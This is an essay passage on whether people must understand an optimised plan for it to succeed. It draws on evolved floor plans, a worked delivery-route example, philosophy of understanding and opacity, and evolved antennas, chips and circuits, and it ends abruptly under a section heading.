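# Must People Understand an Optimised Plan for It to Succeed?

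## The question, and a school floor plan that raises it

Mathematical optimisation means finding the best option among many, where a formula defines what counts as best. People use it to pick trades for a portfolio, set the control surfaces of an aircraft, draw up work schedules and allocate resources. In their lecture slides, *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe summarise the approach as "say what you want, not how to get it". An algorithm then works out how to get it. The resulting plan can be excellent and still baffle the people who have to use it. A planner may be able to read every entry in Tuesday's schedule without knowing why it differs so much from Monday's. Can such a schedule count as a success if nobody understands it?

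A school is a convenient first example because nearly everyone has had to find a classroom in one. In *Evolving Floorplans* (2018), the artist and programmer Joel Simon used a computer to rearrange the layout of an elementary school in Maine.

### How the layout came about

Simon gave his program the school's rooms and the expected flow of people between them, and set it to search for layouts that needed little walking and little hallway. He deliberately ignored convention and whether anyone could build the result.

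The search method was a genetic algorithm, which is loosely modelled on natural selection. The program starts with a random batch of candidates. In each round, it scores them, combines the better ones into offspring, changes the offspring slightly at random and uses them to replace poor candidates. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Genetic Algorithm* applies the method to a problem small enough to do by hand, finding the x between −10 and 10 that makes x² smallest. The random starting values are −3.5, −1.5, 6, 9.3 and 2.2. The two with the lowest squares, −1.5 and 2.2, become the parents, and their average, 0.35, is the offspring. A random change of −0.05 turns it into 0.3, which replaces 9.3, the worst of the batch. After one round, the best candidate has moved from −1.5 to 0.3, closer to the correct answer of 0.

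Simon's program had to cross candidate buildings with one another, so he represented each building as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point stands for a room and records its size. Each line joins two rooms and carries a weight, and rooms that must adjoin, such as the cafeteria and the kitchen, get the maximum weight. He took the crossing rule from NEAT, a method for evolving neural networks. NEAT tags genes with their history so that a program can match up two graphs of different shapes.

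To turn a graph into a floor plan, the program first placed the rooms roughly, then ran a physics simulation to settle where the centre of each room would lie. It then drew walls around the centres, which produced many-sided cells rather than rectangles, and added the hallways last. *Self-Organising Floor Plans in Care Homes* (Carta, St. Loe and colleagues, 2020), which Simon co-wrote, explains the hallway technique, which imitates foraging ants. Simulated ants explore somewhat at random, and those that find something useful leave a scent trail that draws others, so good paths emerge from the traffic. Simon's program ran the ants along the edges between rooms, pruned and smoothed the paths they settled on, and made hallways wider where more people would use them.

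A few genes set the parameters of the simulations, and the simulations produced the whole network of hallways, so nobody drew them. If a teacher asked why the corridor outside her room bends to the left, the only answer would be that the bend survived a long computation, because no architect chose it.

Simon published two main layouts. Both keep down traffic between classes and the use of material, and the second also keeps fire escape routes short. The Architect's Newspaper compared them with the usual school, a long corridor with classrooms off its sides, and they look nothing like it. In another experiment, Simon rewarded windows, giving classrooms priority over storage rooms, and the program produced plans full of interior courtyards. He called the results "biological in appearance, intriguing in character and wildly irrational in practice". He had "very mixed feelings" about the project,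 thought the method was probably too complicated, and said that ignoring the laws of architecture had made the results very hard to evaluate.

### What the program searched for, and what a school is for

An *objective* is the formula that gives every candidate plan a score, which the algorithm tries to make as high or as low as possible. In Simon's first layout, it combined traffic between classes with material. A *constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its score. For example, the kitchen has to adjoin the cafeteria even if separating them would save some walking. Simon put fire escape into the objective, so a program can choose a longer escape route if that improves the rest of the score enough. A building code that sets a maximum distance to an exit works as a constraint, so a plan must stay within that distance however well it scores otherwise.

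An *optimal plan* meets the constraints, and no other permitted plan beats it on the objective. Simon was right to put "optimized" in quotation marks above his layouts, because a genetic algorithm doesn't prove that its result is optimal. It stops after a set number of rounds, or when the score looks good enough, and returns a *best-found plan*, the highest-scoring plan that the search has turned up, without proof that none is better. TU Delft describes methods of this family as yielding "near-optimal" solutions, but the procedure doesn't measure how near. Anyone can see that 0.3 is close to the answer in the x² example, but nobody can see how close a school floor plan is to the optimal one.

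Proof of an optimum can take a very long time even for a tidier problem. In 1972 the planners of a university hospital in Regensburg, Germany, had to assign 30 facilities to 30 locations. In problems of this type the objective is the sum

$$\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{p(i)p(j)}$$

where f is the traffic between facilities i and j, p(i) is the location given to facility i, and d is the distance between the two locations. There are about 10³² possible assignments. The planners got usable layouts in time by rules of thumb, but the proof of the optimum came only in 1999, and it turned out that at least 256 layouts share the best possible score. The objective gives no ground for choosing among them. Someone who wanted the one that visitors could most easily find their way around would have to bring that wish from elsewhere, and it may be worth bringing, since optimal solutions to the same kind of problem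 can differ a good deal in how readily people grasp them, as *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) points out. Hospital planning still uses these methods: Gao, Wecken and colleagues (2025), in *Using of a Metaheuristic Algorithm as an Approach to the Low-threshold Creation*, treat hospital layout as the same mathematical problem and apply a genetic algorithm to cut logistics and labour costs.

The *purpose* of a plan is what people want it for, and the objective may capture that only in part. Readers of the discussion site MetaFilter found such gaps in Simon's school within hours. In the thread *Biological in appearance, intriguing in character and wildly irrational* (2018), one pointed to windowless classrooms, a round gymnasium that would not fit most courts, and a stage cut off from any seating. A teacher liked the look of the building but warned that classrooms far from square "can be a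 real pain". None of this shows a fault in the search, since Simon had not, for instance, asked for seats by the stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the general danger much earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he urged people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

### What success could mean

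A plan can succeed by scoring best, by working when people use it, or by serving its purpose. People can easily mistake one kind of success for another, especially when the plan scores well.

Carta and colleagues adapted Simon's algorithm to an existing care home in Winnipeg, grouping bedrooms, kitchens and lounges into small units and shortening the distances within and between the units. They then simulated residents walking through the old and new plans. The average trip fell from 73 metres to 37. The paper says this halved the total length of residents' journeys, which slightly overstates the drop. The simulated residents made about 13 per cent more trips in the new plan, so the total fell by a little over 42 per cent, which is still a large improvement in simulated walking distance.

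But the walkers were simulated, and they headed for common rooms that came into their field of view. No resident has tried the plan, so we don't know whether it works in use. The paper lists disorientation and trouble finding the way among the continuing problems of care homes and cites evidence that simple layouts help, but it leaves wayfinding to future work. A shorter route does little for a resident who cannot find it. Simon's school is in the same position, though he never proposed building it. One MetaFilter reader guessed that pupils and staff would prefer rectangles, which take less mental effort, even if they had to walk a few hundred extra feet a day. A better walking score could not refute that guess, because it is about how well the building would serve the people in it, which the score does not measure.

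### Whose understanding, and what for

Understanding a plan roughly means knowing why its parts are as they are, well enough to say what would change if the situation changed. Simon told the magazine Dezeen that designing free three-dimensional forms for several objectives at once is "past human cognitive ability". He was talking about producing such designs. People often follow a solution they could never have found, so they might still be able to understand the result.

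*A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) claims that being able to explain a solution can matter as much as its optimality, or more. That claim is hard to assess without knowing who needs the explanation. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) make this point about machine learning systems in *Interpretable to Whom?*, and distinguish six roles, from the people who create a system to those who audit it. For plans, a slightly different list is more useful. The designer, who for the school was Simon, sets up the problem. The operators carry the plan out; here they are the builders and, later, the staff who run the school. (Tomsett and colleagues use "operator" for whoever feeds a system its inputs.) The occupants are pupils and teachers. An overseer, such as a school board or a fire inspector, must approve the plan or stop it. The plan also affects people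 who may never enter the building, such as parents and taxpayers. One person can have more than one role. A teacher leading a fire drill, for example, is both occupant and operator.

These people would also need understanding for different reasons. Sometimes it is part of the aim. An architecture student who evolves floor plans to learn what makes a school compact has failed if she learns nothing from the winning plan, however well it scores. A school district that wants children to get to lunch sooner would not count that as a failure. Simon's aim was closer to the student's, since his stated research goal was to see how a mix of techniques lets complex floor plans evolve. That requires some understanding of the method, but not necessarily of each hallway.

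People may also need to understand a plan to carry it out. Churchman and Schainblatt (1965), in *The Researcher and the Manager*, asked how managers come to use the results of scientific work. Vollmer (1965), in *Commentary*, sets out the positions they compared. Researchers might hand over solutions for managers to take or leave; managers might learn what researchers do; researchers might learn enough about managers to persuade them; or each side might come to understand the other's problems. Churchman and Schainblatt favoured mutual understanding. Bennis (1965), in another *Commentary*, was not convinced that it was always necessary. He had seen plenty of real collaboration without it and thought trust could largely take its place, though he expected mutual understanding to matter more where a problem touched human values. Their debate was about people understanding each other, which is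 not quite the same as understanding a plan, but a manager who trusts the researcher may well adopt a plan without understanding it.

More recent work on optimisation emphasises what happens after a plan is adopted. *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) argues that users who can interpret a solution can adapt it on the fly when circumstances change. In the school, only some people need to do this. Builders need measurements and pupils need to know which door leads to the gym, but neither group needs to know why the gym is there. A teacher whose usual way out is blocked during a fire needs to understand the layout well enough to find another. A head who has to fit in another class next year needs to know the reasons for the layout, because people will no longer move around the building as the plan assumed.

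People may also need to understand a plan to know whether it is good. An inspector can measure escape routes without knowing why the hallways bend, so understanding seems unnecessary for judging that property. But measurement did not reveal the missing seats by the stage, because nobody had thought to measure them. Carta (2021) argues in *Self-Organizing Floor Plans* that designers who use such tools keep full control because they model the problem and evaluate the results at every stage. Simon's experience is a reason not to assume this, since he built every step himself and still found the layouts very hard to evaluate. Wiener had already warned in his paper that automation can take from designer and operator "an effective understanding" of the stages by which a machine reaches its conclusions, and that this affects their ability to foresee unwanted consequences.

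Finally, planners may owe an explanation to the people affected, whether or not it improves anything. In *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, Goerigk and Hartisch (2022) give the example of workers who want to know when a schedule will put them on overtime or weekend shifts. They also mention the European "right to explanation", which is meant to let people ask about algorithmic decisions made about them. Such a right would probably not apply to a floor plan, which is not a decision about any one child, but the moral claim might. A parent could accept the inspector's measurements without understanding any of the reasoning behind the layout, and still think somebody owes her an explanation of why her daughter's classroom has no window.

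## What it is to understand a plan

The parent, the fire inspector and the teacher leading a drill would each ask something different about the school's layout. It is easier to tell such questions apart on a much smaller plan. A van leaves a depot, delivers to a bakery, a clinic, a hotel and a school, and returns. Seven roads join the five places:

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Depot to bakery | 4 |
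| Depot to clinic | 7 |
| Depot to hotel | 9 |
| Bakery to clinic | 5 |
| Bakery to school | 6 |
| Clinic to hotel | 4 |
| Hotel to school | 5 |

The objective is to minimise total driving time, not counting time spent at the doors. The only constraint is that the van must reach the clinic within 15 minutes of setting off. A program tries all 24 possible orders of the four stops and returns clinic, hotel, school, bakery, which takes 7 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 4 = 26 minutes.

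### Five things to know about the route

A new driver reads the list on her phone, so she knows *what to do next*. She may know nothing else about the route, and may well wonder why the bakery comes last when it is only four minutes from the depot.

A driver who has worked in the town for years can tell her why each stop comes where it does. The quickest way home from the school passes the bakery, so stopping there on the way back adds no driving. Going to the clinic by way of the bakery takes 9 minutes instead of 7. The loop would be just as short in reverse, but the van would reach the clinic after 19 minutes, which is too late.

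Now suppose the road between the hotel and the school closes. The best order becomes hotel, clinic, bakery, school, which takes 34 minutes. Keeping the old order and driving round the closure takes 36. The experienced driver can probably work out what to change, because he knows that the clinic came early only because of its deadline, and the new order still meets that deadline by reaching the clinic after 13 minutes. But a relief driver with printed instructions for every closure also knows what to change, and may not know why.

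Someone can know *that the route is the shortest* without knowing why. A clerk could add up the minutes for all 24 orders from a table of driving times, without seeing a map, and find that no permitted order beats 26 minutes. If the new driver asked him about the bakery, he could say only that the other orders take longer. The experienced driver has a reason for every stop, but he has compared only the few orders that occurred to him, so he can't rule out a better one. The programmer doesn't know where the van is going today, but does know *how the computer found the route*, which was by totalling the minutes for every order and keeping the quickest that meets the deadline.

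The philosopher Michael Lynch, in *Understanding and Coming to Understand*, draws a similar distinction using the example of directions to Larissa. One person looks up the way on a phone, and another remembers it from last year. A third can also explain why certain routes that look good on the map are difficult or impossible. Lynch holds that all three know the way, but only the third understands it, because that person can rule out the alternatives. Understanding the van's route likewise requires knowing the reasons for the order of its stops and what would change it. It doesn't require a proof that the route is the shortest, or knowledge of the search that produced it.

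### Whether a memorised explanation counts

Suppose the new driver memorises her colleague's explanation that the bakery comes last because it is on the way home from the school. Does she understand why it comes last?

Philosophers have argued over similar cases. Stephen Grimm retells one of Duncan Pritchard's examples in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. A boy comes home to find his house burned down, and the fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard thinks the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. In a moral example from Alison Hills, someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms, but has no answer when asked about fish or about animals reared in better conditions.

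Hills concludes that understanding why something is so means having certain abilities, such as the ability to draw the relevant distinctions and reach correct conclusions about similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that she calls this "cognitive control", meaning that people who understand can work with the relation between a reason and what it supports, and draw further inferences from it.

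For the van, the equivalent of Hills's question about fish might be what the driver should do on a day when the school cancels. A driver who has only memorised the explanation will probably cross the school off her list and drive to the clinic, the hotel and the bakery. That takes 24 minutes, because she has to double back past the clinic. A driver who understood the explanation would notice that the reason for the bakery's place in the order no longer applied, and might find the 22-minute round that visits the bakery, then the clinic, then the hotel.

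Grimm puts the difference in terms of dependence. A person can accept the sentence "the house burned down because of the wiring" without understanding why the house burned down. Understanding comes from seeing how the fire depended on the wiring, so that sound wiring would have meant no fire. The dependence needn't be causal in the everyday sense of pushing and pulling, so the account can also apply to plans. The bakery's place at the end of the list depends on the lengths of the roads and on what the firm is trying to minimise.

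So Grimm and Hills agree that a driver who merely repeats the explanation doesn't understand the route. But Grimm is more willing to credit people with understanding when they grasp only a little. He thinks he understands why his eyes water when he chops onions, although a chemist who knew which sulphur compounds were responsible would understand it better. He likewise credits the boy with some understanding if the boy sees that the fire depended on the wiring. He also doubts that anyone can believe one thing happened because of another without grasping some dependence between them. A boy who grasped none might believe only that whatever the fire chief said was true.

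Linda Zagzebski takes the stricter view that people cannot acquire understanding by testimony, partly because it comes from mastering a skill and nobody can hand over a skill by describing it, as Tsai (2014) reports in *Technê and Understanding*. If this were always true, the experienced driver could never get the new one to understand the route just by telling her about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample from Grimm in which you ask a colleague why she is late, she answers "traffic", and you seem to understand at once because you already know what traffic does to journeys. Similarly, an experienced driver who heard that the bakery was on the way home from the school would see the point at once because he can picture the streets, while a newcomer would have to memorise the words. Whether an explanation makes a plan understandable therefore depends a good deal on what its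 audience already knows.

Some philosophers see nothing special in the abilities that Hills and Grimm describe. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red takes an ability, since you would have to notice if it were green. That may make the boundary between knowledge and understanding less sharp, but still only one of the two drivers can rearrange the round when the school cancels.

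It may also matter where an explanation comes from. Suppose the new driver got hers from an app that keeps drivers happy by making up plausible reasons, and this one happened to be true. Kvanvig (2003) argues that a person can still understand despite this kind of luck, so long as they have an accurate grasp and no sign that anything is wrong. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck can undermine understanding just as it undermines knowledge. The new driver will do equally well on this round whoever is right, but a dispatcher deciding whether to rely on the app's next explanation has reason to care how it produced the last one.

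### Seeing the route as a whole

The reasons given so far each explain a single stop. Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, thinks this misses what is distinctive about understanding, which she takes to involve representing things in a form other than sentences, such as a mental image or a diagram. Anyone who sketches the town will see, without a separate explanation for each stop, that the depot, clinic, hotel, school and bakery form a ring and that the best route goes round it.

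The road closure gives her view some support. When the road between the hotel and the school closed, the clinic moved from first stop to second, although nothing about the clinic had changed. A driver who had learned one reason for each stop would have had no cause to reconsider the clinic's position.

The ring is also false, strictly speaking, since it leaves out the roads from the depot to the hotel and from the bakery to the clinic. Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, argues that we shouldn't insist that understanding be true to the facts, because scientists understand the world through idealisations and models that don't mirror them. In Elgin's account, understanding depends partly on whether people can apply what they have grasped to new cases. The ring passes that test well enough on an ordinary day but fails badly when the hotel road is closed. A driver who knew only the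 ring would then go out to the hotel and back, then out to the school and back, and take 42 minutes instead of 34. Grimm, who requires an accurate picture of what depends on what, could say that she never fully understood the route, while Elgin could say that she understood it well enough for the days she had to deal with. On either view, a firm that wants to know whether its drivers understand a route has to decide which changes they should be able to handle.

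It can't find out by asking them whether the route makes sense. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are quite wrong. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes a rough measure that doesn't rely on the feeling of understanding: how wide a range of circumstances someone can make predictions about, and how precise those predictions are. The paper treats this as only one criterion among several. Still, the measure puts the three drivers in a sensible order, with the experienced one first, then the one who knows the ring, then the one who has memorised a sentence.

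### Opaque models and opaque plans

Most philosophical work on opacity in computing is about programs and models, and only some of it applies to the plans they produce. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result deserves belief. A large simulation has too many steps for anyone to know them all. The lecture slides *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science* quote his 2004 conclusion that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" in computational science.

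His definition makes opacity relative to a person, but not everyone's does. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that "opacity" can refer to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people dealing with it. The second meaning matters more for plans. An *opaque plan* is one whose reasons its users cannot grasp, even when they can read every instruction. The van's route may puzzle a newcomer, but it isn't opaque, because she could learn the reasons in five minutes. A round with 40 stops has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders, and the best one may well be opaque to everyone at the firm.

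For Humphreys, the elements that matter are steps in a computation, but for a plan they are its reasons. A person can understand either without the other. If a neural network that nobody could follow had proposed the four-stop route, the experienced driver would understand the route just as well as he does now. Conversely, anyone can follow a program that tries every order, but ten stops can be visited in about 3.6 million orders, and the route the program returns may still baffle the drivers.

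The philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency into three kinds. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, which here means knowing that it tries every order and keeps the quickest one permitted. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. All three concern how the computer found the route, so at first sight they have little to do with why the bakery comes last. Functional transparency is especially unhelpful for explaining that, because the same algorithm produces every route the firm uses.

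Sometimes, though, the answer to a question about the plan is in the program. When the hotel road is closed, the van passes the bakery both on its way to the school and on its way back, and the route takes 34 minutes whichever time it delivers. If a driver asks why the list puts the bakery before the school, facts about the town won't explain it. The reason may be that the program tried that order first and replaces it only with a strictly shorter one, which is a matter of structural transparency. If instead the route makes no sense because the program used last month's driving times, someone has to look at the run to find the error.

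The computer scientist Zachary Lipton draws a distinction in machine learning that needs more adjustment to apply to plans. Some models are simple enough for a person to work through the whole calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. Others are opaque, and people get an explanation of their outputs afterwards. Working through a plan in one's head is easy but is little evidence of understanding, since the new driver can rehearse her four stops and add up the 26 minutes without learning any of the reasons for the plan.

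A closer parallel is a planning rule that a person can apply in her head, such as "go to the nearest place you haven't visited yet". That rule gives the order bakery, clinic, hotel, school, which takes 28 minutes, two more than the best route. But the driver can say exactly why each stop comes where it does. When the hotel road closes, she can apply the rule again without help, though her new route takes 38 minutes and the best one takes 34.

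Explanations given afterwards carry over better from models to plans, and they are easier to check for plans. An explanation of a model's output is supposed to describe what the model computed, and it can be convincing but wrong. The routing program only added up minutes and never computed that the bakery is on the way home. That explanation is still true, because it is about the roads, and anyone with a map can check it. They can also use the map to reject a false explanation, such as that the clinic comes first because it is nearest to the depot, since the bakery is nearer.

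### The dispatcher who cannot say why

Before the firm bought its program, a dispatcher with thirty years' experience drew up the rounds. They were good, but he shrugged when anyone asked for his reasons. Did he understand the rounds he drew up?

Zagzebski and Pritchard would probably deny that people can understand a plan without being aware that they understand it. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, quotes Zagzebski's claim that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it. The standard contrast is with chicken sexers, who reliably tell male chicks from female ones but may be unable to say what they base their verdicts on. They know which chicks are male, but they don't seem to understand anything that others don't.

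Grimm thinks this is too demanding, because young children seem to understand things that they can't put into words. When infants of seven to ten months see a bean bag fly out from behind a screen and the screen is then removed, they look for longer if nobody is there than if they find a person. Children of two or three can work out whether the shape, colour or size of a block makes a machine play music. How long an infant looks is fairly weak evidence that it understands that one thing depends on another. The music machine provides better evidence, because the children had to identify the feature that mattered and could sometimes try the blocks themselves.

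Expertise may even come with an inability to explain. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of how people acquire skills, which Tsai summarises, novices follow explicit rules, while experts see what to do without applying rules. Tsai separates having a skill from being able to explain it. Shooting well doesn't give an archer an explanation of archery. In Tsai's view, understanding comes from the ability to explain, so the dispatcher would not count as understanding the plan.

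A better test would be to watch what the dispatcher does when something changes. Suppose he puts the hotel first when the road closes, goes back to the old order when it reopens, and moves the bakery when the school cancels. Then his choices follow what the route depends on, and it would be odd to deny that he understands the route just because he can't explain it. If he can only sort finished routes into good and bad ones, he is much more like the chicken sexer.

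If the dispatcher's skill counts as understanding even though he can't explain it, then people who use an opaque algorithm don't lack understanding merely because they can't explain its plan. They can even get correct answers about changes by telling the program that a road has closed and reading off the new route. But they can't anticipate that route, because they rely on the program to adapt the plan. This causes trouble when the program has no input for what has changed, such as a street market outside the bakery, or when a wrong driving time produces a strange route and none of them can tell that it's strange. The dispatcher might have noticed the problem. His skill has limits too, though, and since he can't explain how he decides, he can't warn others where those limits are.

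Users can pick up some of this ability by experimenting. A new driver who spent an afternoon closing roads on the screen and watching the order of stops change would probably come to understand the four-stop route quite well, but she might never understand a route with 40 stops.

In the meantime she is no worse off with the program than she was with the dispatcher, since he also gave her a list without reasons. But the firm has lost something, because it used to employ someone who understood the routes.

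## Machine designs that work although nobody can say why

Engineers build an antenna, measure how well it works and then leave it alone, whereas drivers have to follow a delivery route and sometimes change it halfway through the morning. So if any design can succeed without anyone understanding it, a device like an antenna should be able to.

### An antenna for three satellites

On 22 March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. Each needed an antenna to communicate with the ground in the X band, a range of microwave frequencies. The specification set the frequencies for sending and receiving and the directions in which the signal had to be strong. The antenna also had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. The mission's contractor designed one by hand, a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound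 round the same axis.

In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) describe how they evolved competitors to it. They used two evolutionary algorithms, both related to the one that arranged Simon's school. One represented an antenna as a branching set of instructions for building it, and the other as a list of numbers. A simulator predicted each candidate's performance. Lohn told SpaceNews that the computer took about ten hours to produce the initial design.

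The team built the best antenna from each algorithm, and both outperformed the contractor's in tests. Efficiency was 38 per cent with two helices on the spacecraft and 93 per cent with two evolved antennas. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues wrote at the time that an evolved antenna, if it qualified for flight, would be the first evolved hardware in space.

According to a NASA brief, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the mission changed the satellites' orbit, and therefore the antenna requirements, while the antennas were already going through flight-qualification tests. An engineer who understood the first designs might have known which bend to alter. The team instead adjusted the fitness functions (the field's usual name for the objective), ran the algorithms again, and had a new design in less than a month. The antenna that flew looks like a bent paper clip.

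The engineers knew what the antenna had to do and could calculate how well it would do it, but they could not give a reason for each bend. An engineer can say roughly how a helical antenna's signal changes as the winding gets tighter, but nobody had a similar rule for the evolved wire.

### Radio chips that resemble QR codes

Phones, car radars and satellite links use chips to send and receive radio signals. These chips include a metal pattern whose shape determines how signals of each frequency pass through it. Engineers describe this behaviour with *scattering parameters*, which measure how much of a signal bounces back from the connection where it enters and how much comes out at the others.

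Designers usually start with a familiar shape and adjust it until it has the parameters they want. In Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), the engineer Kaushik Sengupta calls wireless chips "fundamentally handcrafted". His group reverses this process in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), starting with the parameters it wants and having an algorithm look for a shape that produces them.

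*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* summarises the search, in which each candidate is a grid of small squares, each with or without metal. A chip 300 micrometres across has 15 squares to a side, which allows about 5 × 10⁶⁷ patterns. Chip area costs between $5,000 and $200,000 per square millimetre, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), so making a batch of 4,000 candidates of this size to test them would cost at least $1.8 million. Simulating them all properly would be slow.

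The team trained neural networks on simulated examples to predict a pattern's behaviour from its picture. An evolutionary algorithm then worked through batches of 4,000 patterns, scoring each by how close its predicted behaviour came to the target. The algorithm designed a 300-micrometre chip in about six minutes, where traditional methods would have taken 21 days. The team had some of the designs made, and they performed much as the networks had predicted.

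An earlier paper from Princeton, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), gives measurements for an amplifier designed to cover 30 to 100 gigahertz. The metal pattern at its output is, in the paper's words, "seemingly arbitrary-looking". The finished amplifier delivered between 47 and 89 milliwatts across 30 to 94 gigahertz, with an efficiency between 16 and 24.7 per cent.

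In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta says of the group's structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He told the story again in the July 2026 issue of IEEE Spectrum. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes his remark that one amplifier looked like "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code", and adds that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports a little more cautiously that the layouts matched experienced engineers' work and outperformed it in some cases.

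### A circuit that depended on more than its wiring

The oldest and most puzzling of these devices is a circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved in 1996 to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells. Loading a string of bits sets what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to, so the same chip can become many different circuits. He let the algorithm use a block of 10 by 10 cells but gave it no clock, the regular pulse that keeps the parts of an ordinary digital circuit in step. It is hard to see how so few cells could tell the tones apart without a clock, because the cells react within billionths of a second and one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

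Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes testing every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The program set up each circuit, played the tones and measured the voltage. After about 5,000 rounds of 50 candidates each, the resulting circuit told the tones apart perfectly.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. It could do without most of them. But some of the cells it needed had no connected path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they could make no difference. They must have affected the other cells in a way the diagram doesn't show, perhaps through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours. Thompson also evolved a circuit that distinguishes the spoken words "go" and "stop". Davidson (2007),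 in a magazine article first published in 1997, reports that Thompson "does not know how it works".

### The argument from working devices

All three cases support the same argument:

1. The device met its specification in physical tests.
2. Nobody understood why it worked.
3. A device that meets its specification in physical tests is a success.
4. So a device can succeed even though nobody understands it.

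One good example is enough to show that an optimised plan can succeed without being understood, though it leaves open whether other plans need understanding. An antenna has no operator who must carry it out and no occupant who must find their way around it, and it is hard to see why anyone would owe the public an explanation of its bends. The remaining reason to understand the antenna is to know that it is good, which the engineers could check by testing it.

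The test results look solid. Sengupta told Live Science, in *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, that the method has pitfalls which human designers still have to correct, and many of the algorithm's designs did not work. Those failures don't count against the chips that passed, but the algorithm's record is too mixed for engineers to trust a chip without measuring it.

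The claim that nobody understood the devices is less secure.

### How much people did understand

The antenna's designers understood the mission's requirements, the simulator's physics and the tests. They could also have straightened any bend in the simulated wire to see how the signal changed, just as the new van driver could close roads on a screen to see how the route changed. An engineer who spent a few weeks doing this might have come to understand the antenna fairly well, but nobody working on the mission had a reason to try.

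The chip designers understood a good deal too. Engineers still choose the circuit's architecture and electrical connections, according to Electronics For You, while the algorithm works on the physical layout. Conventional chips are also often too complex for a person to fully follow what happens inside them, according to Live Science, so manufacturers stay close to what has worked before. Sengupta's chips are harder to understand than conventional ones, but the difference is one of degree.

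"Nobody can say why" may also mean only that nobody has tried for long. Sengupta was describing how the layouts strike an engineer, not reporting a trial in which engineers worked for months to explain one and failed. Thompson's circuit did get that kind of attention. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), he and his colleague Paul Layzell worked out much of how it operated, although they still could not explain part of how it timed the tones. The circuit had worked perfectly well in the three years before that analysis, which is all the argument requires.

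Some questions about these designs may have no interesting answer. Saha, Newell and colleagues, who design radio circuits by a related method, point out in *K-TRAIL* (2026) that many different layouts can behave almost identically. If an engineer asks why a particular square has metal in it, the answer may be that the random starting pattern had metal there and removing it would have made no difference. In that case, an engineer who can't explain the square isn't missing anything about how the chip works. The timing of the van's bakery delivery was similarly arbitrary when the hotel road closed, because the van passed the bakery twice and could deliver either time.

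All this weakens the claim that nobody understood the devices, but doesn't defeat the argument, which needs only the narrower claim that nobody understood why this particular shape worked and the device met its specification anyway. That seems true of the antenna and the chips. It was even more clearly true of Thompson's circuit when he first tested it, because the circuit relied on physical effects that he couldn't identify.

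### When the room got warmer

Thompson's circuit is also the best evidence that passing a test isn't the same as succeeding. The temperature around the chip varied by about 10 °C while the circuit was evolving, and the finished circuit worked throughout that range but performed worse outside it. Its performance also dropped when Thompson moved the same arrangement of cells to a different part of the chip, though about 100 more rounds of evolution restored it. Nor did the circuit work reliably on other chips of the same type.

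Ordinary digital circuits work on any chip of the right type, even though no two chips are physically identical, and neither are two regions of one chip. Small differences in how fast the cells switch don't affect a circuit with a clock, as long as every signal settles before the next pulse. Thompson's circuit had no clock, and it evidently depended on details of the silicon that vary from place to place. The algorithm scored every circuit on the same block of the same chip in the same room, so a circuit lost no points if it would fail elsewhere.

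Whether Thompson's circuit succeeded depends on its purpose. He wanted to find out what evolution could do with real silicon if he dropped the usual rules of design, and for that the circuit was a great success. This purpose also gave him a reason to understand the circuit, which a manufacturer might not have had. A company that wanted to sell a million tone detectors would have called the same circuit, with the same test results, a failure.

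A device that meets its specification in tests is a success only if the tests cover the conditions in which people will use it. Understanding the device is one way to find out whether they do. An engineer who knew why the circuit worked could have predicted that it would fail in a hotter room. Even someone who knew only that the circuit needed cells with no connection to the output had good reason not to put it into production.

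### More testing instead of understanding

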